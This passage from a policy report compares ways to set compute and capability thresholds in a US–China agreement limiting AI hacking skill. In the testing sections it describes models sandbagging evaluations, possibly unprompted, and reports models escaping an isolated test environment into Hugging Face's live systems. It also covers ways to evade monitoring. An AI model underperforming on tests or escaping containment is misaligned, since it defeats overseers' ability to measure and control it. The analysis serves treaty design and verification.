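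Enforcing a ban on research would mean tracking the relevant people and interviewing them regularly. Barnett thinks this is feasible while few people can advance the frontier, though some could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. States may be no more willing to open classified research programs than to open military data centers. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, watching human researchers will not help much.

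MIRI would also have inspectors check that any training run above 10²² FLOP used only methods that existed before the agreement. If that worked, r for monitored runs would be 1 and the threshold would not go out of date. Developers who found new methods in secret could then use them only in runs below 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the ceiling. By the lifetime formula, it would take 50 months before such runs could match what 10²⁴ FLOP could do at the start if r is 3, and 20 months if r is 16. Secret research would presumably go more slowly. MIRI calls its thresholds a gamble that neither amount of compute is enough for superintelligence.

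### Less time to answer a violation

An agreement can also weaken while training methods stand still, because the stock of chips keeps growing. This is the subject of Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which models two countries that have both paused the development of stronger AI. One is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumes work, it advances through its own research and by learning from the leader:

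monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

A follower that cheated at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. So the follower would need 8.6 months if it waited a year before cheating and 5.7 months if it waited two, although the visible gap between the countries would stay the same throughout.

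The leader has to discover the violation within that time. In Gan's example, each country values the agreement at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and cheating without being caught in time at 3.2. Monitoring produces findings at an average rate of m per month, so a cheater escapes for w months with probability e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) + 3.2 × e^(−mw)

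This works out to m × w ≥ 0.383, so the countries need more monitoring when there is less time. But each unit of m lowers a country's payoff by 27, and the agreement gives each country only 1.5 more than a race would, so neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by that limit gives a minimum w of 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this in month 19 of the pause, after which the monitoring needed would lower each country's payoff by more than the agreement raises it.

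Gan chose these values for illustration, and the date is sensitive to them. Halving the price of monitoring makes cooperation last at least until month 32, where the model stops applying, while doubling it prevents cooperation from starting. A two-month delay in responding to a violation brings the date forward to month 11. Rivals that are closer in compute also have less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the original monitoring price.

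The model contains no training-compute threshold, so month 19 is not an estimate of how long one would last. It does add a second reason a threshold would weaken over time, and the two effects multiply. Suppose a hidden program's computing power quadruples in a year, as it would at Gan's rate, and better methods cut the compute it needs to a third. A forbidden run that would have taken twelve months would then take one. Tracking every new chip to a monitored site, as MIRI's draft proposes, would stop most of the growth in hidden computing power but would not slow the improvement in methods.

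An agreement limited to hacking would probably stop being worth its cost sooner in this framework. Much of the value that Gan assigns to cooperation comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, so countries that expected only a drop in break-ins would pay for less monitoring.

### Targets that become harder to attack

The level of hacking skill that counts as dangerous, which this report has so far treated as fixed, rises as defenders repair the flaws that attackers use. A model that could break into most company networks in 2026 may be able to break into few of them in 2029 if their owners have installed patches and tightened their controls. Nuclear negotiators did not face this problem, because cities could not make similar repairs to protect themselves from a bomb of a given yield.

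The lifetime formula can allow for this. Suppose that better defenses raise the compute needed to train a dangerous model by a factor of d each year, if training methods stay the same. The requirement then falls by r / d a year instead of r, and the lifetime becomes:

t = ln(C₀ / T) / ln(r / d)

If r is 6 and d is 2, a threshold with a tenfold margin would last 25 months instead of 15. If d were as large as r, the threshold would never go out of date in this way. But nobody has measured d, and it may be small.

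Zero Energy gives a rough idea of what stronger defenses can do. Its controls kept out GPT-5.6 Sol in every attempt but did not stop the two newer models. AISI's systems lacked the patches released from September 2026 onward, and nobody responded to alarms, so an up-to-date, monitored network would have been harder to attack. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

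Haigh advised organizations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to disconnect old systems they cannot patch, and added that none of this advice was new. If organizations have not followed it so far, d has probably been low. It could rise quickly if they start using AI to find and repair their own flaws. AISI describes the open-weight lag as a period when defenders with access to the best closed models can do this before attackers get equally strong models. A lag of four to seven months is short for a hospital or a power company that can't easily take its systems offline.

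The level of capability that counts as dangerous can also fall as attacks get cheaper. People who could never have hired an expert can afford an attack that costs $168. If the price falls to a few dollars, an attacker can use the same modest skill against thousands of networks and needs only a few of them to be badly defended.

Researchers could estimate the combined effect of better defenses and cheaper attacks by testing the same open-weight model every year on a cyber range that copies the patches and defenses then in common use. The decline in its success rate would show how quickly a fixed level of skill becomes less effective, and the change in cost per success would show how much cheaper attacks offset that decline.

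## Ways to adjust, supplement or replace a fixed threshold

Negotiators can lower the compute threshold as methods improve, count more of the compute behind each model, or freeze the methods so that a given amount of compute continues to indicate the same capability. They can also replace the per-model threshold with a limit on each developer's total compute or with tests of models' hacking skill. Each option fixes a weakness of a fixed threshold, but most make another weakness worse.

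### A threshold that falls every year

The simplest repair is to write the expected decline into the agreement. If T₀ is the threshold at the start, the threshold t years later is:

T(t) = T₀ / rᵗ

If negotiators guess r correctly, the threshold keeps marking the same level of capability. A schedule also has a political advantage, because it would lower the threshold unless the United States and China both agreed to stop it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

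The drawback is that smaller and smaller clusters can reach the threshold. The table starts at 10²⁶ FLOP with r = 6 and uses the earlier assumption that H100 chips run 8-bit operations at half their maximum speed.

| Years after the start | Threshold (FLOP) | H100 chips that reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 60 |
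| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 10 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2 |

Scher and colleagues think monitors could find 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On this schedule, the cluster that monitors would need to find shrinks below 1,000 chips after 17 months and below 100 after 33. After 45 months it is smaller than the 16 chips that their draft leaves unmonitored. A schedule that started at 10²⁵ FLOP would reach that point in 29 months, and one that started at their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would reach it in 14 months. If the decline continued, it would eventually reach consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

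A schedule also commits both sides to a guess about r. With r set at 6, the threshold would be 19 times too high after three years if the true rate were 16, and 8 times too low if it were 3. Progress is also uneven. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which would have immediately put a schedule with r = 6 more than a year behind.

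Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat r, the rate of efficiency gains, as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because better defenses may make a given capability less dangerous. They also see reasons to raise a threshold, for example if regulators learn that the models it covers are harmless. They call for a review at least every couple of months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly. An agency with its own authority could do this, but two rival governments seem unlikely to renegotiate a treaty limit that often.

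### A threshold tied to the largest models

Kumar and Manning describe a threshold that moves in the opposite direction. At the start of each three-month period, a regulator would note the largest model trained so far. Any new model within a factor of ten of it, or larger, would then face extra reporting. (They also consider factors of about 3 and 32.)

A threshold set relative to the largest run keeps the number of new models covered each year steady. If the largest run grows fourfold a year and the forecast's pattern holds, a fixed threshold covers about nine more new models each year than the year before, and a schedule at r = 6 covers about 21 more. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 15 new models every year.

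But dangerous models fall below a rising threshold sooner than a fixed one. Suppose the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, which puts the threshold at 10²⁶, and a dangerous model also takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A year later, the threshold has risen to 4 × 10²⁶ and the compute needed has fallen to 1.7 × 10²⁵ (again with r = 6), so the threshold is 24 times the compute needed. After two years, it is nearly 600 times.

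The design is better for finding capabilities nobody has seen before. Heim and Koessler consider models above the current frontier the most important to cover, because their dangers are the hardest to predict. But a state could raise the threshold for everyone by training one very large model, even a mediocre one. If the design were used as a ceiling, it would become a fixed number, because nobody could lawfully exceed the existing record.

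### Effective compute

An agreement could instead limit effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by rᵗ. If the agreement fixes r in advance, this limit is equivalent to the falling schedule, because C × rᵗ ≤ T means the same as C ≤ T / rᵗ. It therefore has all the same problems with small clusters.

The parties still have to agree on r. Under a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the reference date is lawful if r is 3, because its effective compute is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same run is unlawful if r is 6 (3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) or 16 (2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP). Researchers have published estimates across that range, so each government could choose one that suits it. A common r also favors the side with better methods, which does more with the same allowance, while the other side's effective compute is raised to reflect improvements it hasn't made.

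The alternative is to measure each model's efficiency instead of assuming it. This means testing the model and estimating its "effective compute", the amount of compute older methods would have needed to match it. Heim and Koessler point out that the result depends on the test. Prediction error changes smoothly with compute but is a poor guide to what a model can do in practice, whereas scores on practical tasks are more relevant but can jump unpredictably. Researchers haven't agreed on which to use, or on whether to measure before or after fine-tuning. The measurement is also only possible after training, and checking it may require a company to reveal how efficient its methods are. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now, although companies can use it internally to decide when to run safety tests. If the test measures hacking ability, negotiators might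 as well use the score directly.

### Counting the compute behind a model's ancestors

Adjusting a threshold doesn't help if the relevant compute isn't counted. Epoch AI argues that regulators could cope with better pre-training methods simply by updating their thresholds. Other techniques that developers keep adding, such as distillation and reward models, are harder to account for, because nobody knows how much capability each one contributes or how they interact.

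An ancestry rule would count the training compute of every model that a new model was built from or learned from. This would cover distilled models, which learn from a teacher model and may use little training compute of their own. Adding up the compute would count the same teacher's training once for every student, but the parties could instead require testing for any model that learned from one that had needed testing.

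This version requires a record of which models a new model learned from, but no calculation. Public web pages contain a lot of text written by AI models, so almost every new model has learned something from a large one, and the rule would have to set a minimum share of such text in the training data. It would also depend on records that neither side wants to open. Under an ancestry rule, the White House's claim that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model would become an accusation of breaking a treaty, and settling it would require Anthropic's customer logs and Moonshot's training data.

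Even a complete count of training compute excludes the compute used to run the finished model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold might become as powerful as one above it if it uses more compute on each task, though a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in that compute. The paper suggests, as one possible fix, adding a second, lower threshold alongside the one at 10²⁶ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the same gap, along with distillation and cheap fine-tuning, among the main ways that compute thresholds become less effective over time.

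### A list of approved methods

MIRI's draft tries to hold r at 1 instead of correcting for it. A technical body would keep a list of approved techniques, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those. The restriction would cover model designs, training algorithms, and ways of selecting and generating data. It wouldn't apply to prompting or anything else that doesn't change the model's parameters, so developers could keep improving scaffolds.

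The inspectors who approve each run would check its training code for unlisted techniques. Once training began, the developer could make only small changes that the body had approved beforehand. Scher and colleagues also propose that the body monitor these medium-sized runs for signs that methods are improving despite the ban, and adjust the thresholds if they are.

If it works, the threshold doesn't have to fall toward the size of clusters that nobody can find. The most obvious drawback is the loss of useful research, and the draft includes exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars that are meant to limit it. Secrecy is likely to be a bigger obstacle. The technical body can't approve a technique it doesn't know about, so a company with a valuable unpublished method would have to reveal it to foreign inspectors or stop using it. Inspectors may also miss progress that comes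 from the data, because a developer could use a forbidden method to prepare a dataset somewhere else and then train on it with ordinary code.

The list would come too late for hacking in particular. Distillation and reinforcement learning on software flaws already exist, so a list of older methods would presumably allow both. Developers who are behind could also keep catching up for some time by adopting the leaders' existing methods, and a published list would show them what to copy.

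### Limits on a developer's total compute

An agreement could limit the total compute a developer uses for research and development in a year, rather than set a threshold for each model or training run. Epoch AI suggests regulating organizations as one way to avoid arguing about which kinds of compute count. The total would include compute used for teacher models, generated text, reward models and failed experiments. A developer that trained ten specialist models just below a per-model ceiling and distilled them into one would have to count the compute for all ten.

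Companies spend much more on research compute in total than on final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI. Final training runs took 9.6 percent of the about $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that published their accounts before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments, generated data and models the companies never released.

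These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, so the final run's share of the FLOP is probably higher. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model. Without that model, the figure would be about 12 percent.

A limit on a developer's total compute can't replace a limit on single training runs. If final runs normally take a tenth of the total, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP a year would usually keep the largest model to about 10²⁵ FLOP. But a developer that already knew what worked could skip the experiments and spend the whole 10²⁶ on one model. Followers can do this most easily because they can learn from the leaders' published papers and models. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their figures. MiniMax's higher share of compute spent on final runs fits it, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too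 few to settle the question.

A limit on research compute might also slow the progress that makes thresholds go out of date. Barnett concludes that only very tight caps would slow that progress dramatically, and that governments would also need measures such as legal restrictions.

A limit on research compute would be hard to verify because research can look like ordinary commercial use. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks, which is the same work as answering customers' queries. A government could also divide a program among several laboratories that each stayed below the limit, so a treaty would probably have to cap each country's total. Someone who downloads an open-weight model needs hardly any research compute.

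### Testing for hacking skill

A test of a model's hacking skill measures something much closer to what the treaty is meant to limit than training compute does. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, every member has already published a safety framework that covers cyberattacks, and most of the thresholds in these frameworks describe capabilities. The members have largely settled on two dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself.

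The wording would be open to much dispute in a treaty. Several companies ask whether a model gives "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined these terms. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated takeover of a corporate network protected by best practices, such as full patching. On a strict reading, GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy range would not count, because the range lacked the latest patches.

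The frameworks also focus on unskilled attackers. The Forum notes that they generally contain little about the most skilled and best-funded groups, which could do the most harm. A treaty between the United States and China would concern those groups, because many of them work for governments.

OpenAI's decision about Astra shows how such a threshold works in practice. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September, after more tests, that it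 had. OpenAI released the model two days later with extra safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 had scored 32 percent in July. OpenAI suspected that the flaws or their solutions might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than the company's previous model, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

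This is strong evidence of a dangerous capability, although all of it comes from OpenAI. It is less clear that a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems. OpenAI judged the evidence as a whole, which a company can do under its own rules. A treaty would need both sides to agree in advance on what result would count. A limit written as an ExploitBench score would have needed replacing within months.

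Someone also has to decide how much capability is too much. Koessler and colleagues suggest first setting an agreed limit on a risk, such as the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of economic damage, and then working out which capabilities would push the chance above that limit. Governments may well disagree about the limit.

MIRI's main objection to capability limits is that tests come too late, because a model must exist before anyone can test it. Barnett adds that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy. MIRI's draft partly addresses the objection by letting inspectors examine saved versions of a model during training and order a pause if they see worrying capabilities. The objection is also weaker for hacking than for superintelligence, because a model that is too good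 at hacking can do a great deal of damage but other countries would still be able to respond.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rejects tests as the primary threshold because they can't cover every risk from an advanced model. In an agreement limited to hacking, tests would only have to cover hacking risks.

### When a rival runs the tests

A company that tests its own model has the weights, can switch off the safeguards and has no reason to hide the results from itself. Rival states testing each other's models would have none of these advantages.

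Testing puts both sides' secrets at risk. If the test runs on the owner's computers, the owner sees the tasks and can train the next model on them, but if it runs on the tester's computers, the tester could copy the weights. A good test may also reveal software flaws that could be used in attacks, as when Astra found two unknown flaws during an evaluation. OpenAI is reporting those to the software's maintainers, but a government that found them while testing a rival's model might prefer to keep them secret.

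The tester needs access to the model, which governments have started to restrict. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). An order like this would also require a license for a Chinese inspector.

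The owner can also make the model underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging, for example by training it to fail at anything that looks like a test. Heim and Koessler note that a deceptive model might sandbag unprompted. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, though a high score is still good evidence that it is dangerous. Low scores are weak evidence even when the owner is honest, because a model that completes an attack in one attempt out of ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time. More attempts would fix this problem but not sandbagging. To counter sandbagging, the tester would want to train the model further to bring out hidden skills, which requires access to the weights.

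Finally, testing reveals the owner's methods. To show a model at its best, the owner has to supply the scaffold and tools that it would use in a real attack. The choice of targets also reveals which attacks the tester fears. Heim and Koessler add that even publishing the scores can show competitors how far a company's methods have advanced.

Whoever runs a test also has to contain the model. In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated. The models escaped and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the weak isolation rather than any intention of the models. An escape would be much harder to explain if China were testing an American model, or the United States a Chinese one.

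States can avoid most of these difficulties when the model is available to the public. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before the company's own deadline for releasing the weights. But a government has little reason to make public the models it builds for its own hackers.

### Three models under each design

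Suppose an agreement has been in force for two years and the largest training run so far took 10²⁷ FLOP. Three models show what each design would cover:

- A very large model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is poor at hacking.
- A distilled model that took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, learned from a teacher that took 10²⁶, and is good at hacking.
- An open-weight model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and became good at hacking when another group added 4 × 10²¹ FLOP of cyber training.

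A good design would leave the large model alone and cover the other two.

| Design | Large model | Distilled model | Fine-tuned open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Threshold falling from 10²⁵ at r = 6, or effective compute | Covered | Covered | Covered if the original training counts |
| A tenth of the largest run | Covered | Missed | Missed |
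| All compute in the ancestry, above 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Approved list alone | Allowed if it used old methods | Allowed if it used old methods | Allowed; the added training is too small to inspect |
| Developer's yearly total above 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered only if the same developer trained the teacher that year | Missed |
| Cyber tests for every model | Cleared | Caught unless it underperforms | Caught only if someone submits the new version |
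| Compute above 10²⁵ selects, tests decide | Tested and cleared | Never tested | Never tested |

Only a test can show that the large model is not dangerous. A threshold that triggers testing would subject it to one unnecessary test, while a ceiling would ban a useful model. The falling threshold does best on the two small models because it has dropped to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP by then. If Kumar and Manning's pattern holds, it would also cover more than 50 new models a year, most of them probably harmless. It would cover the fine-tuned model formally but not in practice, because the group that modified it could do the work on 16 chips in about three days without telling anyone.

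### Compute to select, tests to decide

Most writers on the subject favor using compute to select models for testing and the test results to decide what happens to them. Heim and Koessler recommend this approach for domestic regulation, as do Koessler and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version in which models above a compute threshold are compared with a reference model to see whether they are substantially more capable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also suggests that compute may be most useful as an initial measure for choosing which models to evaluate. For rival states, using compute first also limits the number of intrusive tests.

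The strongest objection to a compute trigger is that it never selects small specialised models. A trigger at 10²⁵ FLOP might not have selected Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is better at building exploits than GPT-5.5 according to Xiaomi's own figures. Lowering the trigger to 10²⁴ FLOP would include that model, but not a later one that reaches similar capability with less compute than the new trigger.

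One option is a separate, much lower threshold for models with cyber training. Heim and Koessler set two conditions for such thresholds. More compute must reliably mean more risk in the field concerned, and few enough developers must be above the threshold for regulators to deal with them. They doubt that specialised biological tools meet either condition, partly because those tools need about a hundredth of the compute of a general model. Cyber fine-tuning can take less than a thousandth, so the second condition looks even harder to meet for cyber models.

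Testing every capable open-weight model, whatever its compute, would probably achieve more. Without needing anyone's permission, the institutes could fine-tune each model for hacking before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to measure how capable an attacker could make it. This would cover much of what criminals can obtain, but not a small model that an intelligence service trained for itself. A thousand H100 chips could perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months, in a building with cooling equipment like a hospital's, and the service would have no reason to publish the model.
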